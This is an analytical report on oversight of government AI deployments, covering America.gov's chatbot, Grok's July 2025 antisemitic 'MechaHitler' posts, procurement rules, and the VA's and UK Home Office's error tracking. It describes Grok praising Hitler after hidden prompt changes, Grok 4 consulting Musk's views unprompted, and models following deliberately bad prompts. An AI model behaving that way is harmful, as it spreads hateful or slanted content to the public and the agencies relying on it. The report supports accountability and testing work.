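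An edit to the chatbot's rules is the simplest explanation for Tuesday's refusals. Within a few hours of the launch, it refused questions from reporters at different newsrooms on subjects as different as elections and grocery prices. But if edits explain the whole timeline, somebody tightened the rules on Tuesday, loosened them by the evening, tightened them again by Wednesday morning and loosened them that afternoon. Four changes in about 30 hours are believable for a team whose new product was getting heavy news coverage. The second set of restrictions would also have covered fewer subjects than the first, since the chatbot still answered AFP's question about inflation on Wednesday.

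Engineers often release an edit to a few servers before the rest, which could explain why New Jersey and Arkansas got different responses. The edit could also have come from outside the Studio and GSA. Changes to Grok's instructions had already altered its public answers in 2025.

The builders did prepare responses for particular requests. For example, Stan reports that anyone who typed "play Minecraft" got a rewritten version of the poem that ends the video game, with the player turned into a "constituent". A special rule about elections would therefore not have been technically unusual, but this feature is no evidence that one existed.

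Chance could have produced the same mix of answers even if nobody had changed the system. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, told Lotz that a factual question with political overtones might fall right at the model's threshold for what is too political. The model could then answer it once and refuse it the next time, "purely probabilistically". Scribner found a similarly vague boundary around financial advice. In reply to a question the site itself suggested, "How can I invest in my child's future?", the chatbot first said that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described ways to invest.

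Wording matters near such a boundary. In Jacksonville, Florida, an Axios reporter asked who had won the 2020 election, then asked what federal sources said about it, and got different responses. But mentioning official sources did not reliably avoid a refusal, since a question about what government documents said about January 6 also failed. Wording may also explain the apparent difference between states, because the colleague in Arkansas typed "who won the 2020 election?", while Lotz describes asking who won in 2020.

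Nesting also suggested that the two models might treat these questions differently. If the site sends a fixed share of questions to each, both kinds of response should have appeared from the first hour. The early reports are mostly of answers, so this explains Tuesday only if someone shifted questions from one model to the other, which would again be a human decision. The models might also have separate jobs, with one writing the answers and the other checking them. Scribner notes that the site doesn't prominently identify its models, so a user with a screenshot of a bad answer may not be able to tell whether Google's or xAI's model wrote it.

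### How a two-hour memory hides the cause

America.gov's privacy notice says the site may cache responses for up to two hours, meaning it stores them temporarily so it can reuse an answer instead of generating a new one. To find a match without keeping the question, the site stores a hash of it, the same kind of fingerprint that Ojewale and colleagues use to protect an audit trail. Changing even one letter normally produces a different hash and therefore a new answer, unless the software cleans up the text before hashing it.

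Caching alone cannot explain the refusals on Wednesday morning. If the site kept to its own caching limit, anything stored on Tuesday had expired overnight, and the refusal Lotz got at 9:15 was generated no earlier than 7:15, so something in the system was still producing refusals that morning.

Caching makes the other explanations harder to tell apart. Suppose the model refuses a borderline question half the time, and ten people type it in identical words within two hours. Without a cache, the chance of ten refusals is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so anyone who saw them would reasonably suspect a new rule. If all ten share one cache, the other nine get the first person's result, and the chance of ten refusals is one in two. Several reporters who got the same answer might therefore have seen a single random result.

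It also qualifies Gebbia's promise that updates to government websites would reach America.gov immediately. If an agency corrected a fee on its page at 10 a.m., someone who asked a common question about that fee could still get the old figure shortly before noon.

To test whether chance explained the change, an outsider could have asked the question dozens of times within an hour, varying the wording slightly to avoid cached answers. Most of the published results come from single attempts. A government investigator could find the cause more easily if the log also recorded which of the two models responded and whether the answer came from the cache. The notice says that the AI providers do not retain prompts or responses, so neither Google nor xAI should be able to reconstruct the exchange, but it does not rule out a fuller log at GSA.

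The most useful disclosure would be a dated history of changes to the system prompt, the guardrails and the choice of model from the launch until 4:47 p.m. on Wednesday. If the history were empty, nobody at GSA or the Studio had caused the refusals by editing the system, and the best explanation left would be chance, combined with caching. If it had entries at the times when the answers changed, it would show that the system had been edited and who approved the edit. GSA could publish the times and a fingerprint of each version without revealing the prompts, so the security argument that Britain's GDS makes for withholding its own prompts would not apply.

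Without that history, the most likely explanation is that someone edited the chatbot at least once on Tuesday, and that chance, staggered releases or caching caused some of Wednesday's confusion. Legum goes further, saying the administration censored the chatbot. His timeline shows that the answers changed after they had embarrassed Trump, which is suspicious, but it doesn't show who changed them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the variation might be due to probability, or that the guardrails might be steering the output toward "what the president or his party wants." Even a confirmed edit wouldn't prove the motive. The team might have wanted a chatbot that handled passports and stayed out of arguments, though that wouldn't easily explain why it refused a question about official grocery prices.

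### Health answers and the pages behind them

The refusals drew most of the attention, but many more people are likely to ask the government about their health than about Obama's birthplace. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), an epidemiologist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported that it got some right and some wrong.

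A count of right and wrong answers would not show who should correct the wrong ones. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. One of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), changed its website in November 2025 to say, falsely, that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a false assertion and points to decades of scientific consensus. The CDC had broadly followed that consensus until then, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026).

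Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot finds the CDC's page on the subject and repeats its wording accurately. The answer would be misleading, but it would get a perfect 1 on Chaturvedi and colleagues' support score. This resembles the cash rule example, where the page was outdated, except that the CDC changed its page on purpose. Google and xAI can't fix that by improving their models, and the Studio could fix it only by telling the chatbot to distrust a federal health agency.

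If the model instead ignored the page and answered from its training that vaccines do not cause autism, the parent would get accurate information. But the answer would break the site's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources", and a guardrail that compared the draft with the retrieved page should block it.

A tester therefore has to grade each answer twice, once against the page it cites and once against the medical evidence. If the answer misstates a correct page, the error is the model's, but if it accurately repeats a wrong page, the error belongs to the agency that published the page.

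Official sources spread across 29,000 websites will sometimes disagree, and the search ranking then determines which one reaches the user. On launch day the chatbot called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had rebranded the department as the Department of War. The old name could have come from an older federal page or from the model's training.

Because the chatbot draws on official pages, its answers can also contradict officials. Trump had claimed in August that the country required 72 "jabs" for children. When Legum asked about this, the chatbot replied that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians, and that its materials describe protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, with combination vaccines reducing the number of injections. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which AFP quoted, found in initial analyses that the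 chatbot generally backed its answers with government records, including when they contradicted the administration. The chatbot can keep doing this only as long as agencies leave those records online.

### The contracts and Congress

FedScoop could not determine at launch how the government had procured the two models. The White House did not immediately answer its questions about the agreements or privacy protections for users. GSA already offered agencies commercial AI services at almost no cost through its OneGov program and access to several models through a platform called USAi, but FedScoop did not report that America.gov used either.

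The contracts could show whether Google and xAI must warn GSA before they change a model, and whether they must help investigate a bad answer. GSA has drafted a standard clause on such duties for the government's AI suppliers, and it is also the agency that would need them for America.gov.

Congress might ask for the contracts, but its early reaction was mostly amusement. Democratic lawmakers shared the chatbot's answers about the election, and Senator Adam Schiff of California called one of them "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration."

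An executive order that Trump signed on November 20, 2026, would now complicate a formal inquiry. Federal contractors must tell the White House about requests from Congress and follow White House instructions on what to withhold, according to Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Under the order, agencies should consider ending the contracts of companies that don't comply, or barring them from future ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as protecting executive privileges against "congressional overreach".

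Suppose a Senate committee asked Google whether it had changed Gemini on September 29. If the order covers Google's agreement, the company would have to notify the White House before deciding what to hand over. The Studio, which built the chatbot, is a White House team, so it could influence what its suppliers disclosed about the chatbot.

### Forms and renewals in 2027

America.gov is due to expand beyond answering questions by early 2027. According to the site, people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there, and to enroll in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. Gebbia gave the example of a newlywed who changes their name and submits the documents without leaving the site.

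Most of the work behind such a transaction happens elsewhere. The order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). A group of former government technology leaders wants to go further and change the systems that determine eligibility for federal and state benefits and enroll people (Robles, 2026, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*). Either way, an application could fail because of the chatbot's explanation, the form, the connection between two systems or an eligibility rule in a state's software.

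Caching will need a different design as well. Thousands of people might type "What is the status of my application?" and each would need a different answer. The software would have to include the user's identity in the fingerprint or turn the cache off for personal questions. A mistake could show one applicant another's details, which is much worse than showing an outdated fee.

The chatbot doesn't require an account today, so GSA may have no way to find the people who received a particular wrong answer. Once users sign in through Login.gov to complete a form, GSA could in principle warn them, as GDS could in Britain. But the order's ban on a centralized system of records may limit how much of each exchange GSA can keep. The ban protects people's privacy, though it could also leave GSA with the conversation and the Medicare agency with the form. An applicant who chose the wrong plan on the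 chatbot's advice would then have to persuade the two agencies to compare their records.

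## Grok in US agencies: when the model maker changes the behavior

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions the night before without warning users. GSA was then preparing to offer Grok to federal agencies. Depending on which product an agency had bought, its assistant's behavior could have changed overnight without the agency changing any settings.

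### xAI's explanation

During the July 4 weekend, xAI had edited Grok's published system prompt. In the new version, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Several news reports connected this line with the posts, and xAI removed it on the evening of July 8.

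The company itself blamed other text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated the code that prepares requests for the @grok bot on X. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using. It ran for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. By experimenting with the instructions, its engineers then identified three that had caused the trouble:

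- speak bluntly, even if that offends politically correct people
- pick up the post's tone, context and language, and answer in the same way
- reply just like a human and keep it engaging

xAI said these lines led Grok to match the hostility of the threads it answered. The company deleted the lines, reworked the system and said it would publish the bot's new prompt.

xAI's explanation that Grok was copying its users is probably incomplete. *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified", because Grok started the antisemitism itself in one widely shared thread while several users pushed back. xAI also said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", but the model still wrote the posts, and another maker's model might not have praised Hitler when given the same three instructions.

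Unreviewed changes had caused problems at xAI before. In February 2025, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, someone made an "unauthorized modification", and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI then promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later, it released an update, and its engineers had to work out afterwards what effect it had.

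xAI said that the July update affected no other service that used a Grok model. If so, government versions did not share the three instructions. The company had not yet announced its government product, and no public account describes an agency receiving such answers. But xAI's statement is the only evidence about what its other services were running that night.

### How a change reaches an agency

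The July update would not have affected an agency whose engineers call Grok through a cloud host, because their requests don't pass through xAI's code for the bot on X. The engineers also write their own system prompt. But xAI can still change the agency's answers by replacing or retiring the model.

An agency that subscribes to a finished chat product is more exposed. The supplier normally writes the product's basic instructions, runs its filters and search, and chooses the model, so it can change any of them without a change to the agency's contract or settings. Official approval may not prevent this, because it often covers the product rather than a particular model. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had the government's FedRAMP security authorization for cloud services. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live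 for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that this happened weeks after one of the company's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack.

### The purchase through Carahsoft

GSA and xAI representatives met on June 4, 2025. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes an xAI service agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25" on the website of Carahsoft, which resells technology to governments. That date was 12 days before Grok's posts about Hitler. About a week after the posts, xAI announced Grok for Government and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which Fortune (2025) noted was likely to raise eyebrows. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received similar contracts.

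GSA's own deal with xAI stalled. By mid-August GSA had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but not xAI, and Carahsoft listed xAI's products only for state and local governments. Two people told Wired that the antisemitic posts had ended the deal. GSA did not confirm this and said that a model's absence was not a final decision. Then, in an email that Wired obtained and Futurism quoted, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House). He asked someone to contact Carahsoft immediately.

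In September 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 per agency until March 2027. xAI would also assign engineers to help the agencies.

Carahsoft holds a GSA schedule contract, a standing agreement under which agencies can place orders. Its *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government* states that agencies must buy Grok through Carahsoft, but assigns deployment support and "model configuration" to xAI. An agency with a complaint about Grok's answers therefore has a contract with a company that cannot retrain the model or edit xAI's prompt. In the agreement FedScoop saw, the indemnification clause, a promise to cover another party's losses, was marked "reserved", which usually means that the parties have removed the text. FedScoop did not report whom the clause would have protected, but it may have been xAI, because federal agencies generally cannot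 make open-ended promises of this kind.

### Who tested Grok for the government

Several government teams examined Grok, and they did not agree.

| Reviewer | When | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | November 2024 | Grok had security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not |
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | During the Biden administration | It declined to use Grok, citing weak guardrails and too little red-teaming by xAI |
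| GSA's AI safety team | Summer 2025 | GSA decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines |
| A GSA team studying AI | Reported in February 2026 | Grok had "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" |
| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Before February 2026 | Memos questioned Grok's safety and its fit with government ethics standards |

*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, published by FedScoop, reports GSA's clearance. The other results come from unnamed people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA had followed its established procedures.

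GSA's two results can both be right. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained that its testers ran models with no system prompt, a normal one and a deliberately bad one. A model could behave acceptably with a normal prompt and still follow a bad one. The July posts came after a bad prompt, so the test with a deliberately bad prompt was the most relevant, but GSA has not published its results.

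Whitman also said that GSA accessed commercial models through cloud hosts and approved them by "family". Grok 3 was available to GSA on Microsoft's cloud. If GSA tested Grok 4 through a cloud host, it tested the model without the prompts and filters that xAI adds to its own subscription product. Approval by family also does not settle how much a model can change before it needs another test.

In February 2026, GSA's own platform, USAi, displayed xAI's logo but did not offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal. Agencies could still buy the model for 42 cents.

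### Grok at the end of 2026

The Pentagon moved faster, reaching a deal in February 2026 to use Grok in classified systems. The following month, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the agreement, the test results and an account of how the department had dealt with the GSA and NSA concerns.

On August 31, Grok went live under the supplier name Starshield AI on GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join too. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while xAI had accepted any lawful use of Grok.

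Grok is accredited on the portal at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified information, according to *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026). The accreditation concerns how securely a system stores and processes data. A secure system can still give biased answers, and the July 2025 update would not have been a security breach.

Grok also became one of the two models behind America.gov in September. In December, the discounted offer to agencies still had about three months left.

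### What the White House requires of sellers

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok's posts. The title suggests that he was responding to a different complaint. The order sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

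In August, more than 30 groups asked OMB to keep Grok out of government because it failed the administration's own standard of neutrality, according to Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business*. GSA approved Grok the next month.

That December, OMB director Russell Vought turned the principles into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to request four items from every seller of a language model. Agencies may request more if the intended use justifies it, for instance when the public will use the model. Few of these disclosures would have revealed the July update.

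| Disclosure | Must the agency request it? | Would it have revealed the July update? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | No, because it governs what customers do |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Unlikely, since xAI blamed code outside the model |
| User guides | Yes | No |
| A way for users to report bad outputs | Yes | Only after someone had seen one |
| System prompts | If it decides it needs more | Only if xAI included the text its code had added |
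| Results of bias tests | If it decides it needs more | Only if xAI repeated the tests after the update |
| Prompts and filters added by a seller that did not make the model | If it decides it needs more | No, because xAI made the change |

The last row is the main disclosure designed for a reseller like Carahsoft. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can provide depends on how willing the model maker is to cooperate, and tells agencies to take this into account. A reseller that adds nothing to the model has little to disclose except the maker's documents.

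The penalty doesn't suit a reseller well either. Agencies must make key disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor "refuses to take corrective action". But Carahsoft, the reseller, might be willing to fix Grok and unable to. At a price of 42 cents, withholding payment would put little pressure on anyone, so the agency's only effective threat is to stop using the model.

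The memo covers new orders from December 11, 2025. Agencies should amend older contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. An agency that bought Grok in October 2025 might have no such terms until it renews. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo also exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them. These systems would normally include the classified ones where the Pentagon agreed to use Grok. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

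Vought tells agencies only to "consider" requiring updated disclosures when a vendor later adds enhancements, features or components. A seller could argue that a reworded prompt is none of these. GSA's own contract clause, however, covers notice of changes. The agency issued the clause for immediate use in October 2026, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

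### What a published prompt leaves out

Some people would hold model makers accountable mainly by making them publish their prompts. xAI's record gives this view some support. Because the company published Grok's prompt, reporters could find the line about political incorrectness within days. The New York Times also compared Grok's answers as the prompt changed. The Decoder reported that by July 11, 2025, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the Times's questions, though Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion.

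But the model may receive more than the published prompt. xAI said that code had added the harmful lines to the bot's requests, so someone who read only the published prompt could have missed them. To rule out such additions, an agency would need the complete text of some actual requests, from its own log or the supplier's.

A model can also do things no prompt tells it to do. When Grok 4 came out that July, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Its official prompt did not mention his opinions and told it to look for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder.

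Even a complete prompt is hard to judge by reading it. xAI's engineers could see every instruction and still needed experiments to find the three responsible, one of which, "Reply to the post just like a human," sounds harmless. An agency official with the same text would have had to run tests too.

Publishing a system prompt could help a maker defend a slanted instruction in it. Under the neutrality principle, developers may build in an ideological judgment if it is "readily accessible to the end user", and a maker could claim that a prompt on a public website meets this condition. The truth-seeking principle would still apply, but proving that an instruction makes answers less truthful is harder than proving that it exists.

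A model maker could object, as Britain's GDS does, that publishing prompts helps attackers, but it could still show its prompts to the agency in confidence. Prompts help testers decide what to check, but they cannot replace the tests.

### Freezing a version

A stricter proposal would let an agency freeze the version it has approved and test every change before accepting it. This would have kept out the July update if the freeze covered xAI's prompts and code as well as the model. In a subscription product, specifying a dated model version would not by itself freeze the prompts and code.

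Freezing a model also preserves the faults it launched with. Soon after Grok 4's launch, xAI found that the model searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company changed the prompt within days and published the edit, as Willison recorded. An agency that had frozen Grok 4 at launch would have kept both faults until it finished testing the fix.

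The surname example shows another limit, because the July posts had become web pages that a later model could find. An assistant that searches the live web can start giving different answers even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov* advertises "real-time data search" as a feature.

Security fixes are the hardest case. If attackers discover a phrase that makes an assistant reveal private documents, testing the fix for two weeks leaves the documents exposed during that time. A supplier with hundreds of customers on different frozen versions would also have to write and check the fix for each version, and some customers would wait longer than others.

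The tests also take staff time. If a maker changed something once a week and an agency retested after each change with a list as long as Alaska's original 91 questions, its staff would have to read more than 4,700 answers a year, which few agencies would keep doing for long.

A workable rule would let the maker install a security fix immediately, but require it to tell the agency the same day what it had changed and keep the previous version available for comparison. Other changes would wait for the agency's approval. The agency would still need to test security fixes after they were installed, because makers would be tempted to label ordinary edits as security fixes, and a real fix to a filter can also block legitimate questions.

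Software could do much of that. If an update spoiled 5 percent of answers on sensitive subjects, and the agency automatically asked 60 varied questions on them every hour, the chance of getting at least one bad answer in a given hour would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. At the price Alaska's integrator quoted, 11 cents for 20 questions, this would cost about $8 a day. Another model could grade the answers and alert a person, though it would miss some errors and raise false alarms.

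The agency then has to be able to act on the alert. Returning to the old version may reopen the security hole, so the agency also needs permission to switch the assistant off or move to another maker's model. xAI switched off its own bot on July 8 before finding the cause. GenAI.mil also offers Gemini and ChatGPT, so the Pentagon could suspend Grok there and its staff would still have an assistant.

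## Staff assistants at Veterans Affairs and the UK Home Office: who records the errors

An agency can suspend a faulty assistant only if it knows about the fault. Reporters could test the assistants in New York and California because they were open to the public. If only officials use an assistant, its mistakes reach the public through the officials' work, such as a doctor's note or a letter refusing asylum. The person affected may never learn that AI played a part, so the agency has to find the errors itself. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, both gave AI tools to staff without a reliable way to find errors.

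### The missing records at Veterans Affairs

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health branch of VA, treats veterans at its own hospitals and clinics. It lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information, VA GPT, which VA created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in medical information, tells the tool what to write, and can then copy the result into the patient's record.

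On January 15, 2026, VA's inspector general warned of a potential risk to patients. The office's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VHA's work on AI depended on an informal collaboration between VA's chief AI officer and the National AI Institute, which had three employees. Neither had coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when giving the tools to clinicians. Task & Purpose, a military news site, noted that the two-page memorandum cited no specific case that put a patient at risk. That is only slightly reassuring, because VHA had no good way to recognize such a case.

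VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system they share with the Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. Inspectors from the VA Office of Inspector General searched it for any mention of AI and found none, according to the office's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published in June 2026.

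This is partly because the system's list of possible causes had no entry for AI. If a chat tool left a drug allergy out of a summary and the patient had a reaction, a safety manager might file the case as a medication error without knowing that AI had contributed. VA also did not label text that staff had drafted with AI, so nobody could search for it later. The patient safety center had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the list, but the two had not reached a formal decision.

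VA could not measure how many clinicians used the tools for patient care. The best indication was a discussion site about VA GPT, which had 10,997 active users over 90 days, though some may not have been clinicians. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an app for sharing them and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA did not check these prompts or what they produced.

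To show how large the problem might be, the inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5 percent rate of invented content. About 44 percent of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If those rates apply to each sentence and errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one serious invention (1 − (1 − 0.015 × 0.44)³⁰). Real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, and VA's tools may do better or worse than the one in the study. The study also found omissions, which are harder to notice.

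### Two tools for the same job

VA was already more careful with its Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. VA classed the scribe as "high-impact" under a 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo uses that term for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health, and requires safeguards including testing before release, monitoring afterwards, training and human oversight.

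VA did not put VA GPT or Copilot Chat in this category, although most of the clinical prompts staff had shared were for tasks similar to the scribe's. VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes something new. One leader explained that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level," which in this case was the individual clinician.

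The leaders had a point about general-purpose tools. Staff can use VA GPT for thousands of tasks, many as harmless as rewording an email. VA could not test them all, but it could have tested the 79 clinical prompts that staff were already sharing.

After the January memorandum, VA gave the patient safety center a place on an AI assessment subcommittee. The center plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to use it. VHA also promised guidance on which clinical uses it will allow, with performance tests, monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. It aims to carry out all three of the inspector general's recommendations by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. Meanwhile, use of the scribe is spreading, and in September Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the department wanted an enterprise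 contract for it.

A new category will help only when the person filing the report knows that AI contributed. Labels on AI-drafted notes would be more useful, because VA could then compare error rates in notes written with and without AI.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office uses two AI tools to help decide asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation shortens the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search uses the department's policy notes to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country.

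Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on October 12, 2026, says that both tools run OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which makes OpenAI the model maker and Microsoft the cloud host. The integrator is less clear, because Open Rights Group has said that a contractor, Methods Analytics, helped develop the tools, while Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* credits the summary tool to the Home Office. Neither tool has an entry in the government's public register of algorithmic tools, which lists the model maker and host of GOV.UK Chat.

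Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, spent six months on the investigation, and two members of Parliament helped by putting questions to ministers. The figures come largely from the Home Office's own answers and disclosures, so they deserve more trust than the group's conclusions about them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) and the independent inspector's *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) provide an official comparison.

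| Measure | Home Office pilots, 2024 | Independent inspection, 2025 | Disclosures reported by Open Rights Group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty interview summaries | 9 percent | Not measured | 22 percent at a first review; 30 of 56 at a second |
| Accuracy of the policy search | 79 percent of 39 users were confident in it | "Varied" reliability | Testing has stopped |
| Quality of decisions | No clear effect from either tool | 54 percent satisfactory, against a target of 75 percent | Not measured |

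In the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The department found no effect on the quality of decisions. This shows that caseworkers could work safely with checked summaries, but it is little evidence of how safely they can work with the unchecked ones they receive now.

Between April and July 2026, experts checked 203 summaries, of which 45 failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30. It is unclear why the second stage covered more summaries than had failed the first. Open Rights Group divides both failure counts by 203 to get failure rates of 22 and 15 percent.

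If the sample was random, the margins of error are about 6 and 5 points, so the higher rate is well above the pilot's 9 percent and the lower rate is only just above it. The tests may also have used different standards. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a summary cannot fail the current check because of an omission. The pilot counted missing information as a fault, so a like-for-like comparison would probably make the new results look worse.

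The most quoted figure, that experts checked only 0.3 percent of summaries, relies on Open Rights Group's estimate that the department processed 70,000 cases in those four months. That estimate may be too high, since the entire queue had fallen below 50,000 the previous November, but halving it would raise the share to only 0.6 percent. A random sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough error rate, but it does almost nothing for the other claimants, whose summaries went to caseworkers without an expert's check.

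Some of the group's claims go further than its evidence. It says the summary tool has no quality assurance, though the 203 checks are a limited form of it. It also notes that monthly decisions fell by about 42 percent from the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 percent. These figures cast doubt on the promised efficiency gains, but staff turnover or a change in the kinds of cases could also have slowed decisions.

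### The department's answers

The Home Office had defended the tools before the investigation came out. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and the department's regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. In *Asylum*, a written answer from April 28, the minister Norris (2026) says caseworkers received comprehensive training in the policy search and could report problems to a special inbox. The department logs every question put to the tool. Norris wrote that experts were still testing the policy search, but by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had ended.

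The answers also conflict with other accounts on when the summary tool came into full use. Norris wrote at the end of April that it was "not yet fully operational." Open Rights Group says it was released to all caseworkers that month. Both could be true if the release was gradual, but an investigator would need the exact date to know which decisions the tool might have affected.

The department does not tell claimants about either tool. Illingworth points out that claimants may correct the interview record but cannot see the summary of it. A claimant who is refused would have no reason to suspect that the summary had left out a fact they had clearly stated.

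### Where a report of a wrong answer can go

Suppose a woman says in her interview that police officers threatened her, and the summary attributes the threats to a neighbor. The difference could decide her claim, because people usually need asylum only if their own state will not protect them. A caseworker notices the mistake and wants to report it.

| Recipient | What it could do | Why the report might stop there |
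|---|---|---|
| Help desk or inbox | Tell the caseworker how to proceed and pass the report on | A busy caseworker may just correct the error and move on |
| The agency's safety or quality system | Connect the error with similar ones | It may have no category for AI |
| Integrator | Change the instructions or add references to the transcript | It needs the transcript, which is confidential |
| Cloud host | Check its filters and which model version it ran | Its service may have worked normally |
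| Model maker | Correct a tendency to confuse speakers | It may never receive the text |
| Regulator or inspector | Demand records and publish findings | It may not take up individual cases |
| Public database | Warn other agencies | It cannot make anyone fix the tool |

According to Illingworth, the inbox received seven reports in four months. If 15 percent of summaries were faulty, caseworkers would have handled thousands of faulty ones, even on a much lower estimate of the number of cases. Some of the faults were no doubt trivial, and some caseworkers may have fixed errors without reporting them. Still, seven reports is far too few for the inbox to serve as the main warning system. Sara Alsherif of Open Rights Group had already criticized the department's reliance on it in June.

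The mistake might come to light only after the caseworker had refused the woman's claim. If she won on appeal, a judge might establish what she had really said. But Tuckett found that since changing computer systems, the Home Office had been unable to send data on appeal results back to the units that made the decisions. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Even with that data, somebody would have to compare the transcript with the summary to see that the tool had caused the mistake.

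Outside the agency, each recipient depends on the one before it to report the error. Microsoft cannot tell from its servers that the assistant put a neighbor where a police officer should have been, and OpenAI can learn about the error only if someone sends an example. The Home Office could remove the names and send a short invented transcript that produces the same mistake. This would protect the woman's privacy and give the maker something to test, but a caseworker with a daily workload doesn't have the time or skill to do it.

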